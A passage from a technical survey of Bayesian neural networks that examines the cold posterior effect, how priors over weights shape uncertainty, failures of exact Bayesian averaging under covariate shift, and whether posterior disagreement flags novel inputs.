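They regard this as a strong indication that the prior is at fault. However, overstating the noise level would also matter more with little data. In the one-weight example, assuming a noise variance of 1 instead of 0.1 changes the variance of the prediction by 0.08 after ten observations and by less than 0.001 after 1,000. The results on subsets therefore show that something in the model is wrong, but not whether it is the prior or the likelihood. The simulation with two clusters makes the prior a plausible cause. Changing the prior's shape gives more direct evidence. *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited* (2021) proposed this as a way to compare candidate priors.

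Noci and colleagues could produce the effect with data curation, data augmentation or small data subsets, each without the other two. They concluded that cold posteriors found in practice probably have several causes and that no single fix will remove them.

### Underfitting

These causes have something in common. For a tempered posterior with $\lambda = 1/T$, Zhang proves that

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\, \mathbb{E}_\lambda\big[-\log p(D \mid w)\big] = -\mathrm{Var}_\lambda\big[\log p(D \mid w)\big],$$

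where both averages are over the posterior at that temperature. A variance is never negative, so lowering the temperature can only reduce the average training loss. In the example with two settings of the weights, going from $T = 1$ to $T = 1/2$ reduces it from 4.14 to 4.05.

If the test loss also falls, then some other distribution over the weights fits both the training and the test data better than the ordinary posterior. Zhang calls this underfitting and concludes that the cold posterior effect requires it. This conclusion follows almost directly from the definitions, so it doesn't identify a cause, but it explains why a wrong model is not enough to produce the effect. In one of Zhang's linear regressions, a misspecified likelihood led to overfitting, and a warm posterior predicted best. In others, with exact inference and more weights than observations, a wrong prior or likelihood led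 to underfitting, and cooling helped.

The result also helps make sense of the other explanations. A prior that expects noisy labels, or a likelihood that counts each curated label once, limits how closely the posterior fits labels that are in fact nearly certain. Zhang found that data augmentation also makes both underfitting and the cold posterior effect worse.

The role of network size is less clear. Zhang found that larger models reduce the effect because they can fit the data more easily, while Wenzel and colleagues found that the best temperature fell as they made networks deeper or wider. These findings may be compatible, because Zhang measures how quickly the test loss improves as the temperature first drops below 1, rather than which temperature gives the best score.

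### Cold posteriors as ordinary posteriors of another model

Some researchers defend cooling by arguing that a cold posterior is the ordinary posterior of a different model. This is true in regression with known Gaussian noise, as the calculation with $T\sigma^2$ showed. Wilson and Izmailov made the argument for classifiers in 2020 by proposing $p(y \mid x, w)^{1/T}$ as a new likelihood.

Wenzel and colleagues found a mistake in it. The new expression does not sum to 1 over the classes, and the factor needed to normalize it depends on the weights. At $T = 1/3$, probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 become values that sum to 0.52, while 0.5 and 0.5 become values that sum to 0.25. Dividing by these totals gives a proper likelihood, but the resulting posterior is no longer the tempered one.

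Zhang, extending earlier work on classification, restores the equality by moving the totals into the prior:

$$p(D \mid w)^{1/T} p(w) = \Big[p(w) \prod_i Z_i(w)\Big] \prod_i \frac{p(y_i \mid x_i, w)^{1/T}}{Z_i(w)}, \qquad Z_i(w) = \sum_y p(y \mid x_i, w)^{1/T}.$$

The bracket is the new prior. It depends on the training images but not on their labels, and below $T = 1$ it favours weights that make confident predictions on those images, whether or not the predictions are right. At $T = 1/3$, it multiplies the density of weights that predict 0.8 on each of 100 images by more than $10^{31}$ relative to weights that predict 0.5.

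Another repair keeps the original prior and assigns the missing probability, 0.48 in the first case, to an extra outcome that never occurs. Wenzel and colleagues rejected this option as un-Bayesian, on the grounds that a model should not give probability to something known to be impossible. In Aitchison's model of curation, the extra outcome represents disagreement among the labellers, which has a probability of exactly 0.48 when there are three labellers.

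Such a reinterpretation justifies cooling only if someone would have chosen the new model on its merits. A preference for confident predictions is reasonable for a set of photographs from which people have already removed the ambiguous ones, but not for predicting which patients will recover, where even a perfect model should often give probabilities near 0.5.

Practitioners also usually sample weights from the cold posterior but predict with the original model's likelihood, which is inconsistent with the rewritten model. For an input with original probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, they predict 0.8, while the rewritten model's prediction would be 0.985.

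A more transparent option is to express the preference for confidence in the prior and leave the temperature at 1. *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* (2024) explores this approach. It also reviews earlier explanations and concludes that the effect has several causes, all of which seem to come from underfitting or from overestimating the aleatoric uncertainty of the training data. Either way, the model needs changing, not just its approximation.

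### Cooling as a repair for poor approximations

Cooling can also help when the model is right but the inference is inaccurate. Mini-batch noise can spread a sampler's weights too widely. Odgers and colleagues proved that mean-field inference overstates the variance on familiar inputs even in a correctly specified linear regression.

Wide networks may need cooling to learn anything under mean-field inference. Zhang and Randrianarisoa studied networks with one hidden layer and no nonlinearity, assuming uncorrelated, equally scaled inputs. They showed that the best mean-field approximation uses at most one hidden unit for its mean prediction, while every other unit keeps its prior mean. Beyond a certain width, all the units keep their prior means. For example, with a single input whose mean square is 1, ten observations with a noise variance of 1, and a least-squares slope of 2, the mean prediction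 at $T = 1$ is zero everywhere once the network has more than 400 hidden units. With 10,000 units, it is zero at any temperature of 0.2 or above.

The exact posterior of an infinitely wide network has a slope of 1.82 on the same data and needs no cooling, so a cold posterior effect in a variational network is poor evidence against the prior or the likelihood. Even when cooling improves such a network's accuracy, it does not make the network a better approximation in every respect, because no single schedule in their analysis restores both the mean and the variance.

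### Temperature and epistemic uncertainty

Nearly all of this evidence concerns accuracy, log-likelihood and calibration, which depend on the model average as a whole. Temperature can affect these scores much less than it affects the epistemic part of the uncertainty. McLatchie and colleagues proved that tempering stops affecting predictive performance under several conditions, including a large sample. *Priors Matter* (2025) cites this result, then reports that cooling helps in reinforcement learning, where agents start with little data.

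The theorem allows temperature to change the epistemic variance, as the one-weight model shows. After 1,000 observations, the total variance of a new outcome is 1.001 at $T = 1$ and 1.0001 at $T = 0.1$. No realistic test set could tell these totals apart, but the epistemic variance is ten times smaller at $T = 0.1$. Anyone who uses epistemic variance to decide where to collect more data would therefore get numbers on a different scale. Deep networks often have more weights than training examples, so the theorem's conditions may not hold for them and temperature can still affect their scores, as the experiments on CIFAR-10 show.

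For novel inputs, it also matters whether one cools the prior. In the regression with two weights, the data carry no information about the prediction at (1, −1):

| Posterior | Epistemic variance at (1, 1), familiar | Epistemic variance at (1, −1), novel |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.095 | 2 |
| Cold, $T = 0.1$ | 0.0095 | 0.2 |
| Tempered, $T = 0.1$ | 0.010 | 2 |

The cold posterior removes nine tenths of the uncertainty at the novel input, even though no observation provides information about it. If the original model was right, a 95% interval there contains only about 78% of outcomes. Tempering only the likelihood leaves that uncertainty intact, because the prior alone determines it. On familiar inputs, the cold and tempered posteriors are almost identical.

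Better predictions on unfamiliar inputs also don't establish that a cold posterior gives better epistemic uncertainty. On handwritten digits with added noise, Izmailov and colleagues found that HMC at $T = 1$ lost accuracy much faster than SGD as the noise grew. At the highest noise level they describe, an individual HMC sample classified about 20% of the digits correctly, compared with nearly 60% for SGD. At $T = 0.001$, HMC performed about as well as SGD. They attribute the poor result at $T = 1$ to the higher training loss of individual samples, which averaging can make up for on clean digits but not on noisy ones. Cooling improves the individual networks by keeping them close to the best solutions, but this also limits how much their predictions can differ.

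A temperature tuned on familiar data is therefore a poor guide to how much uncertainty to report on unfamiliar inputs. In the regression with two weights, raising the prior variance from 1 to 10 would restore the cold posterior's full variance of 2 at the novel input. Its predictions at (1, 1) would hardly change, so a validation set drawn from the training distribution could not show that the correction was needed.

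## Priors over weights and the functions they favour

When the data don't constrain a prediction, its epistemic uncertainty depends only on the prior. People have hardly any beliefs about individual weights, so the practical way to judge a prior is by the distribution over functions that it produces. One can sample a function from that distribution before any training by drawing weights from $p(w)$ and putting them into the network $f(x, w)$, and then examine the result.

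The architecture shapes this distribution as much as the prior over weights does. Compare a model that predicts $wx$ with one that predicts $w_1 w_2 x$, with a standard Gaussian prior on every weight. Both can express exactly the straight lines through the origin, and in both the slope has mean 0 and variance 1. But the probabilities of particular slopes differ:

| Slope | Prior probability under $wx$ | Prior probability under $w_1 w_2 x$ |
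|---|---|---|
| Between −0.1 and 0.1 | 8% | 22% |
| Above 3 or below −3 | 0.3% | 2.0% |

The extra layer makes nearly flat lines and very steep lines more probable, although nobody decided that such lines were more plausible.

The prior's variance also affects how confident an untrained network is. Suppose the logit of an untrained two-class network has a Gaussian distribution centred on zero. With a standard deviation of 1, the network is more than 99% confident about an image about four times in a million. With a standard deviation of 10, it is that confident 65% of the time. The model average doesn't show this difference, because the average prediction is 0.5 in both cases.

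The usual Gaussian prior is popular because it is convenient. It corresponds to weight decay, and researchers often match its variance to that of the random starting weights used in ordinary training. They had chosen that starting variance largely by trial and error, because it made optimisation work. *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?* (2025) still lists the design of suitable priors and likelihoods among the difficulties of the Bayesian approach.

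### Whether an arbitrary prior makes the uncertainty arbitrary

Gelada and Buckman, who work on reinforcement learning, made this the main point of a blog post against Bayesian neural networks. The post responds to Andrew Gordon Wilson's published reply to Gelada's claim on Twitter that such networks make no sense.

Gelada and Buckman assume noise-free labels, so a function has a likelihood of 1 if it reproduces every training label and 0 otherwise. A large network can fit almost any labels, including random ones, so some settings of its weights produce functions that fit the training data perfectly but are wrong on other inputs. Such a function has the same likelihood as the true one, so the ratio of their posterior probabilities equals the ratio of their prior probabilities. Gelada and Buckman call a prior "generalization-agnostic" if it gives the two functions similar probabilities. With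 such a prior, no amount of training data reduces the uncertainty about a new input.

For example, ten photographs that each show a cat or a dog can be labelled in 1,024 ways. If the prior gives every labelling the same probability and the first nine photographs turn out to show cats, two equally probable labellings remain, one for each answer to the tenth. The predicted probability that the tenth photograph shows a cat is therefore still 0.5.

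A second prior puts half its probability on the two labellings in which all ten animals are the same, and spreads the other half evenly over all 1,024. After the same nine cats, the probability that the tenth is a cat is 0.998. Both priors allow every labelling, but only the second lets the model use the nine photographs to predict the tenth animal.

Gelada and Buckman suspected that Gaussian priors over weights give similar density to networks trained on correct labels and networks trained on incorrect ones. A Gaussian density is similar at nearby points, and training changes a network's weights only slightly in either case. They added that practical Bayesian networks might work only because their approximations are far from the true posterior. They described this part of their post as pure speculation.

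The suspicion doesn't account for the size of the region of weight space that produces each function. A function's prior probability, like its posterior probability, is the total probability of all the weights that produce it, so a function that occupies a much larger region can be far more probable even if the density is the same.

Wilson replied that only the prior over functions matters, an argument he expanded in *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning*. A vague prior directly over functions would be disastrous because it would amount to white noise. But a vague prior over the weights of a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across a whole image, gives a structured prior over functions. He also argued that vague priors over weights often describe people's beliefs, since a modeller may have good reasons for choosing an architecture but no preference among its weights.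 He accepted that every prior is imperfect, but said the usual alternative is to ignore epistemic uncertainty.

Wilson and Izmailov support the claim about structure with an experiment from earlier work. Passing CIFAR-10 photographs through a convolutional network with random, untrained weights raised the accuracy of a simple kernel classifier from 54% to 71%. Random functions from such a network must therefore already respond to something in photographs that is useful for classifying them.

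Wilson and Izmailov also measured how strongly the outputs of random networks correlate for pairs of handwritten digits. With a prior standard deviation of 0.1, the average correlation was 0.88 to 0.90 for two images of the same digit and 0.75 to 0.85 for images of different digits. The prior therefore favours functions that give images of the same digit more similar outputs, but only mildly. If two logits are jointly Gaussian with a correlation of 0.89, a random function puts the images on the same side of a two-class boundary 85% of the time, compared with 80% for a correlation of 0.80.

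In their answer on random labels, they distinguish what a model can fit from what it favours. Under the second prior over the ten photographs, for example, the model also fits the first nine labels if they are a mixture of cats and dogs, but its prediction for the tenth returns to 0.5. Wilson and Izmailov showed the same behaviour in a Gaussian process, whose prior over functions is explicit and favours smooth functions. It fitted random labels on CIFAR-10 with 100% training accuracy and 10.4% test accuracy. With the true labels, its test accuracy was 54.3%. They also estimated the evidence, $p(D)$, for the Gaussian process and a Bayesian neural network, and in both models it fell as they corrupted more of the labels.

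This is good evidence that common priors favour functions that generalise over functions that don't, although the exact size of the estimate for the neural network is uncertain because it used a Laplace approximation. The evidence does not show that the preference has the right strength, and the strength determines the uncertainty. Suppose the prior over the ten photographs puts 1% of its probability on the two uniform labellings instead of half. It still favours each of them over any other labelling, but by a factor of about 6 instead of about 500. After nine cats the model still predicts a cat, but with a probability of 0.86 instead of 0.998. Gelada and Buckman's demand for evidence that a prior is good therefore still applies to the size of the uncertainty, even though their guess about Gaussian priors looks wrong.

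### Changing the scale and shape

*What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021), which ran HMC on a ResNet-20, also tested how much the choice of prior affects predictions. It tried several variances for the Gaussian prior on CIFAR-10 photographs and IMDB film reviews, drawing 40 samples at each setting. A very small variance hurt performance by holding the weights too close to zero. Larger variances made little difference, and HMC beat ordinary training at every setting tested.

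The proposed explanation is that a large prior variance favours very confident classifiers. A flexible network can be confident and still fit its training labels, so the data do not correct this preference. Each sampled network may then be overconfident, but because the samples disagree, their average can still be calibrated. On certain test photographs, some sampled networks gave the right class a probability near 1 and others gave it a probability near 0.

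If this explanation is right, changing the prior's scale can change the epistemic uncertainty without changing the prediction. A model average of (0.7, 0.3) can come from confident networks that disagree or from networks that all predict (0.7, 0.3). Accuracy and calibration are the same in both cases, so we cannot use such scores to determine which scale is right.

Regression has the same problem. In the earlier example with two weights, a larger prior variance raised the uncertainty at the novel input but hardly changed the predictions at the familiar one.

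The HMC team compared three priors on the film reviews, with 80 samples each: a Gaussian, a logistic distribution, and a mixture of a wide Gaussian and a narrow one. The logistic distribution has heavier tails than a Gaussian, so it makes very large weights less rare.

| Prior | Accuracy | Expected calibration error | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.866 | 0.029 | −0.311 |
| Mixture of two Gaussians | 0.863 | 0.025 | −0.317 |
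| Logistic | 0.869 | 0.024 | −0.304 |

With 25,000 test reviews, each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.002, so these differences are too small to rank the priors. The team concluded that the architecture matters much more than the details of the distribution over weights. That conclusion fits Wilson's position, but it is based on test inputs that resemble the training data.

*Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited* (Fortuin et al.) looked for better priors by examining the weights of networks trained with SGD. In fully connected networks, where every unit receives all the outputs of the previous layer, the weights had heavy tails. In convolutional networks, neighbouring weights within a filter were strongly correlated. Priors with these features improved performance on several image data sets. These results did not settle whether a poor prior causes the benefit from cooling the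 posterior, because heavy-tailed priors reduced that benefit in fully connected networks while correlated priors slightly increased it in ResNets.

A more direct approach starts from beliefs about functions. In 2020, Tran and colleagues proposed adjusting the prior over weights until networks sampled from it resemble draws from a chosen Gaussian process. A modeller can then specify how smooth the function should be or how far it typically varies, which is easier than choosing a prior for individual weights. The result is still only as good as the chosen Gaussian process, and choosing one for photographs is much harder than choosing one for a curve.

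### Accuracy on corrupted images

The clearest evidence against the standard prior comes from covariate shift. In the 2021 HMC experiment, the team tested its CIFAR-10 networks on photographs with the same 16 corruptions as in the 2019 comparison under distribution shift:

| Method | Accuracy on ordinary photographs | Average accuracy on corrupted photographs |
|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 70.9% |
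| SGD | 83.4% | 71.0% |
| Mean-field variational inference | 86.5% | 75.4% |
| Mini-batch HMC, cyclical | 89.6% | 76.4% |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 88.5% | 77.0% |
| SGLD | 89.3% | 78.8% |

HMC lost its whole advantage over SGD and ranked last. The gap was much larger for some corruptions. On the most heavily pixelated photographs, which a person could still recognise, the Bayesian model average reached 44% accuracy and the MAP solution reached 69%.

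Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, traced the failure to weights that the training data leave undetermined. Their simplest case is a pixel that is black, with a value of zero, in every training image. Many pixels near the edges of the MNIST handwritten digits are like this. In a fully connected network, the weight $w_k$ from such a pixel to a hidden unit is always multiplied by zero during training. It has no effect on the likelihood, so with an independent prior the posterior splits into two factors:

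$$p(w_k, w_{\text{rest}} \mid D) = p(w_k)\; p(w_{\text{rest}} \mid D).$$

The weight's posterior equals its prior, however many training images there are. The MAP solution instead sets the weight to zero, where the Gaussian prior density is highest.

Suppose that noise in a test image raises this pixel to 3. With a standard Gaussian prior, the pixel adds $3w_k$ to the hidden unit's input, an amount with a standard deviation of 3 across the sampled networks. In the MAP solution, it adds nothing. If 100 such pixels rise to 3, their combined contribution has a standard deviation of 30. Izmailov and colleagues used a narrower prior for the digits, with a variance of 1/100, but 100 pixels would still add noise with a standard deviation of 3.

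In a linear model, this noise would increase the spread of predictions but leave their average over many networks unchanged, because the random weights average to zero. In a neural network, the noise passes through a nonlinear function, so it also shifts the average. For example, a ReLU unit with an input of 1 outputs 1, but if noise with a standard deviation of 3 is added to its input, its average output is 1.76. This shift can change which class the network predicts, and drawing more samples does not correct it. On brightened digits, accuracy was 22.3% with 100 HMC samples and 23.4% with 1,200.

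The same reasoning applies to any direction in the input space along which the training inputs never vary. If two neighbouring pixels always have equal values, the data determine the sum of their weights but not the difference, as in the regression where every training input was (1, 1) or its negative. If the two pixels differ in a test image, the prediction also depends on the difference between the weights. In convolutional networks, the weights belong to filters rather than to individual pixels, so the reasoning applies only if the relation holds in every small patch that a filter covers.

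Izmailov and colleagues checked this explanation on the digits. The sampled first-layer weights had almost exactly their prior distribution along directions in which the training images hardly vary, while the MAP weights there were close to zero. Adding noise to test images along the 50 directions of least variation badly damaged the Bayesian average but not the MAP solution. Noise along the 50 directions of greatest variation affected both about equally. The explanation also implies that random noise, which breaks relations between neighbouring pixels, should do more harm than shifting an image, which leaves its small patches unchanged. The convolutional Bayesian network was indeed very robust to shifts.

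Small training sets should cause a similar problem, because they leave more directions in weight space undetermined. With 50 training digits, the MAP solution reached 66.4% accuracy and HMC reached 53.4%, but with 1,000 digits they were nearly equal, at 90.2% and 90.3%.

### Why less accurate inference did better

If the exact posterior causes the problem, a method that approximates it poorly may avoid the problem. Deep ensembles average several approximate MAP solutions, each of which has small weights in the undetermined directions. Monte Carlo dropout and SWAG also stay close to such solutions. Even without weight decay, the undetermined weights usually stay small, because ordinary training usually starts them small and doesn't change them. When Izmailov and colleagues trained networks from larger initial weights without weight decay, the networks became less robust to most corruptions.

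Mean-field variational inference is a more instructive case, because it does try to approximate the posterior. As in the regression with two weights, it cannot keep the difference between two weights uncertain while fixing their sum, so it injects much less noise when two pixels that were always equal come apart. A single black pixel is an exception, since an independent Gaussian can match the prior of one weight exactly. Izmailov and colleagues compared the methods on a fully connected network trained on the digits:

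| Test digits | MAP solution | Mean-field | HMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 98.5% | 97.9% | 98.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 70.6% | 62.5% | 43.2% |
| Motion blur | 86.7% | 82.2% | 82.1% |
| Brightness | 50.6% | 68.9% | 22.3% |
| Stripe | 34.1% | 47.7% | 34.8% |

Mean-field inference was much better than HMC on three of the four corruptions in the table and slightly better on the fourth. Failing premise 1 partly protected it from failing premise 2. Earlier benchmarks in which approximate Bayesian methods handled corrupted images well are therefore poor evidence that the posterior itself would.

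### Honest ignorance or a defective prior

One could defend the exact posterior. The training data carry no information about whether a pixel that is always black matters, so setting its weight to zero assumes without evidence that the pixel is irrelevant. In the regression with two weights, the variance of 2 at the novel input was correct, and the methods that gave a smaller variance were overconfident. On this view, lower accuracy is acceptable as long as the network also reports high uncertainty.

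A linear classifier would behave this way. Suppose its logit for an image is 3, which gives a confidence of 0.95. Noise in the undetermined directions with a standard deviation of 3 lowers the confidence to about 0.80, and a standard deviation of 30 lowers it to about 0.54. The predicted class stays the same, so confidence falls but accuracy does not. In a neural network both can fall, and the defence then depends on whether confidence falls far enough.

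Izmailov and colleagues tested a small convolutional network on corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs. The standard Bayesian average had, on average, a better log-likelihood and calibration error than the MAP solution, so its probabilities did give some warning. But under strong corruption, both scores were much worse than a deep ensemble's. On the most severe pixelation and impulse noise (random black and white pixels), they were worse even than the MAP solution's. For the larger ResNet-20, the Bayesian average's log-likelihood at the highest severity was slightly worse than the MAP solution's on average.

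So the loss of confidence does not reliably make up for the loss of accuracy. Even perfect calibration would be disappointing here, because the digits and photographs are still easy to recognise. Izmailov and colleagues argue that a network with a good representation of uncertainty should not be very unsure about an image that has changed only slightly.

The problem comes from the prior. An independent Gaussian with the same variance for every weight implies that a pixel at the edge of the image is as likely to matter as one in the middle, and that two neighbouring pixels may well have opposite effects. Both assumptions are implausible for images of digits. Bayesian inference keeps them wherever the data do not contradict them, while ordinary training discards them by moving the weights to zero.

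### Priors built from the training inputs

The remedy that Izmailov and colleagues propose is a prior with little variance in the directions where the inputs do not vary. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, their EmpCov prior for the weights into each first-layer unit is

$$\mathcal{N}(0,\; \alpha \Sigma + \epsilon I),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the overall scale and $\epsilon$ is a small positive number. A pixel that is always black has zero variance in $\Sigma$, so its weight has a prior variance of only $\epsilon$. The prior uses the training images but not their labels, so it does not count the labels twice. For convolutional networks, $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the image patches.

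This prior substantially improved robustness for a fully connected network on digits and a convolutional one on CIFAR-10, where it was the only Bayesian variant that consistently matched deep ensembles on log-likelihood and calibration. However, the Bayesian average was still less accurate than the MAP solution on photographs with altered contrast. For a convolutional network on digits, the prior raised accuracy under Gaussian noise from 32.7% to 58.3% but hardly helped with brightness or fog.

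Brightness and fog raise pixel values across the whole image, while added noise leaves their average unchanged. If every pixel increases by $c$, a filter's output changes by $c$ times the sum of its weights. For a filter with 25 independent weights of standard deviation 0.1, that sum has a standard deviation of 0.5. The brightness corruption raised the average pixel by 1.44 in normalised units, so it would typically shift such a filter's output by about 0.7 across the whole image. A large negative shift can push the following ReLUs to zero everywhere and erase the feature. A second prior, SumFilter, therefore favours filters whose weights sum to nearly zero. It greatly improved accuracy under brightness and fog but did not help with Gaussian noise. Heavy-tailed priors such as the Laplace and Student-t distributions, which do not use the inputs, did not match the MAP solution across all the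 corruptions.

EmpCov can also make predictions worse. In one experiment, ten added pixels identified the correct digit in the training images but not in the test images. For the fully connected network, EmpCov lowered accuracy from 90.8% to 87.0% and the log-likelihood from −0.60 to −1.15. The added pixels varied widely in training, so the prior allowed large weights on them.

The prior also removes epistemic uncertainty in the directions it suppresses. In the regression with two weights, with five training inputs at (1, 1) and five at (−1, −1), EmpCov gives the prediction at (1, −1) a variance of $2\epsilon$, which is 0.02 when $\epsilon = 0.01$. The standard prior gives a variance of 2. The smaller variance is right if a difference between the two input features is only sensor noise. But it could be harmful if one region of a medical scan was blank for every patient in the training set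 and a new patient's scan shows a growth there. With the standard prior, the growth would change the network's predictions erratically, and the sampled predictions might differ enough to alert a doctor. With EmpCov, the growth would have little effect on them.

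## Whether the posterior disagrees on novel inputs

A prior such as EmpCov removes some disagreement on novel inputs by design, but premise 4 could also fail under a prior that nobody would object to. To examine it alone, suppose the other three premises hold: the posterior is exact, the prior and likelihood are reasonable, and the model class contains the true process. The question is whether epistemic uncertainty must then rise on a novel input.

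D'Angelo and Henning (2021) show in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* that the posterior need not disagree on novel inputs. Their thought experiment has a model class with only two functions, $g$ and $h$, which differ at every input. The data come from a bounded region and follow $g$. Enough data rule out $h$, and the posterior then has no disagreement inside or outside the region.

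For example, let $g(x) = x$ and $h(x) = x + 1$, with equal prior probabilities and a noise variance of 1. The epistemic variance starts at 0.25 for every input. After 20 observations of $g$ at inputs between 0 and 1, with noise that averages to zero, the odds against $h$ are $e^{10}$, or about 22,000 to 1. The variance is then 0.000045 at both $x = 0.5$ and $x = 1{,}000{,}000$. This certainty is justified, because by assumption one of the two functions is true everywhere. The functions that remain plausible can therefore agree about an input even when it is unlike any in the data.

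A real network can express far more than two functions, and many that fit the data may differ on other inputs. Whether the plausible ones differ there depends on the prior over functions, which has an explicit formula when the network is infinitely wide.

### What the kernel determines

Consider a network with one hidden layer of $M$ units, whose output is a bias plus a weighted sum of the units' activations. Give the output weights independent Gaussian priors with variance $\sigma_w^2/M$. As $M$ grows, the output becomes a sum of ever more and ever smaller independent terms, so by the central limit theorem its values at any set of inputs become jointly Gaussian. This is Neal's link to Gaussian processes, which other researchers extended to deeper networks in 2018. The kernel is

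$$k(x, x') = \sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2\, \mathbb{E}\big[\phi(a(x))\, \phi(a(x'))\big],$$

where $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance of the bias, $\phi$ is the activation function, $a(x)$ is the input to a hidden unit, and the average is over the random weights of the first layer.

For regression with Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the exact posterior variance of the function at $x$ is

$$k(x, x) - k_x^\top (K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} k_x.$$

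The matrix $K$ contains the kernel values between training inputs, and the vector $k_x$ contains those between $x$ and each training input. The first term is the prior variance at $x$, and the second is the reduction from the training data. The observed outcomes do not appear in the formula, so for a given noise level the kernel and the training inputs determine where the uncertainty is high.

Take two noise-free observations, at −1 and 1, with nothing between them. The point 0 is in the gap and the point 3 is well outside the data:

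| Kernel | Variance at 0, before and after | Variance at 3, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, $1 + xx'$ | 1 → 0 | 10 → 0 |
| Squared exponential, length 0.3 | 1 → 1.00 | 1 → 1.00 |
| Squared exponential, length 3 | 1 → 0.006 | 1 → 0.21 |
| ReLU, one hidden layer | 1.5 → 0.08 | 6 → 0.99 |

The linear kernel describes straight lines with a random intercept and slope. Two points fix a line, so no uncertainty remains at any input. The squared-exponential kernel, $\exp(-(x-x')^2/2\ell^2)$, describes smooth functions that vary over a typical distance $\ell$. When $\ell$ is 0.3, the midpoint is more than $3\ell$ from either observation, so the data barely constrain the function there. When $\ell$ is 3, the function changes so slowly that the same two observations nearly determine its value at the midpoint. In the ReLU row, $\sigma_w^2$, $\sigma_b^2$ and the variances of the first layer's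 weights and biases are all 1. Inference is exact in every row, so approximation error explains none of these differences.

D'Angelo and Henning explain why a squared-exponential kernel with a short length scale works for detecting novel inputs. The prior variance is the same at every input, and the data reduce it by an amount that resembles a kernel density estimate, a standard estimate of how common inputs are in each region. The epistemic variance is therefore roughly a constant minus the density of the training inputs.

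The ReLU kernel has neither property. Its prior variance grows with distance from the origin, from 1.5 at 0 to 6 at 3. Its covariance also does not consistently fall as inputs move apart. The function's value at 1 has a covariance of 1.53 with its value at 0 but 3.02 with its value at 3, which is twice as far away. There is therefore no general reason for the posterior variance to reflect the distribution of the inputs.

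### Tests on ReLU networks

D'Angelo and Henning compared kernels on 20 training points from two clusters in the plane. With the squared-exponential kernel, uncertainty was low at the clusters and high everywhere else. With the kernel of an infinitely wide two-layer ReLU network, uncertainty was also low in regions without data, though the network fitted the training points well. They also ran a harder test with 50 points on two concentric rings. With the ReLU kernel, uncertainty was not noticeably higher in the empty centre or between the rings.

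Networks used in practice have finite width, so the team also ran HMC on networks with layers of 5 or 100 units. Even at moderate widths, these showed much the same pattern of uncertainty as the infinite networks. The pattern depended on the activation function. Networks with a cosine activation, which gives a kernel close to the squared exponential, were uncertain away from the clusters. The prior over weights also affected the uncertainty. In a one-dimensional regression, the same network fitted the data well whether or not the prior variance shrank with the layer's width, but its uncertainty away from the data was very different in the two cases.

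These results seem to conflict with those of Foong and colleagues, whose HMC samples and infinite-width ReLU process gave much higher uncertainty between two clusters than near them. The example with two observations shows how both can be true. The ReLU variance is zero at the observations and 0.08 in the gap, so the gap ranks as more novel. But 0.08 is only about 5% of the prior variance there, so the two observations have removed nearly all the uncertainty about a point with no data.

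An earlier version, Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe (2021), in *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?*, acknowledged that its experiments covered only low-dimensional problems. The later paper adds images, and there the ReLU kernel loses its disadvantage. Each model learned to separate two handwritten digits from 1,000 images, and the novel inputs were either the other eight digits or pictures of clothing. The AUROC for the posterior's disagreement was:

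| Kernel | Other digits | Clothing |
|---|---|---|
| Squared exponential, length 1 | 0.849 | 0.893 |
| Squared exponential, length 5 | 0.892 | 0.979 |
| Squared exponential, length 10 | 0.884 | 0.990 |
| ReLU, one hidden layer | 0.884 | 0.995 |

The density argument fails for images because pixel distance is a poor measure of how similar two pictures look. Some novel images were closer to the training digits than some test digits were, so no single length could separate the novel images from the test digits. A short length made the model uncertain about ordinary digits, and a long one made it certain about some novel images.

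The ReLU kernel's high scores do not guarantee that the model will be uncertain on other novel inputs. D'Angelo and Henning also took planes through image space that contained training digits and searched them for the images about which the ReLU model was most certain. These images barely looked like digits. A benchmark with one or two sets of novel images cannot reveal the regions where the model is wrongly certain, because it covers only a tiny part of the images that are not digits.

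### Generalising and flagging

A prior with strong assumptions can improve predictions and also remove disagreement on novel inputs. D'Angelo and Henning illustrate this with 35 noisy points from a sine wave between 0 and 12.5. Uncertainty rises outside that range under a squared-exponential kernel but stays low far beyond it under a periodic kernel, which allows only repeating functions. The periodic kernel had a mean squared error of 0.014 on withheld points, compared with 0.029 for the squared exponential, though the standard deviation of each figure was more than half its value. The periodic kernel also had higher log evidence, at −23.5 compared with −27.6.

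D'Angelo and Henning argue that good generalisation and high uncertainty on novel inputs may therefore conflict. The conflict is clear for a user who wants a warning at every unfamiliar input. It matters less to a user who wants one only when the prediction may be wrong, provided that the wave does repeat outside the original range.

Designers of image classifiers face a similar choice. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that engineers design networks to give the same answer when an object moves within the picture or the image becomes noisy. A warning that depends on the answer changing conflicts with this goal. The team also tested outlier exposure, which trains a network to be uncertain about a chosen set of unfamiliar images. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, this improved the detection of most sets of unseen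 classes, but it lowered accuracy by more than 10% on images of familiar classes under altered conditions, such as noise.

### Detection with a near-exact posterior

The HMC samples from 2021 offer a check on networks of realistic size. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, the team used the ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10 to detect house numbers and photographs from CIFAR-100, which has 100 other classes. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* reports these AUROCs:

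| Method | CIFAR-100 | House numbers |
|---|---|---|
| HMC | 0.857 | 0.881 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.853 | 0.853 |
| ODIN | 0.858 | 0.967 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.882 | 0.991 |

ODIN and Mahalanobis are specialised detectors that need only one ordinary network. ODIN adjusts the network's confidence scores. The Mahalanobis detector fits a Gaussian to each class's features, which are the outputs of the network's next-to-last layer, and measures how far a new input's features are from the nearest Gaussian.

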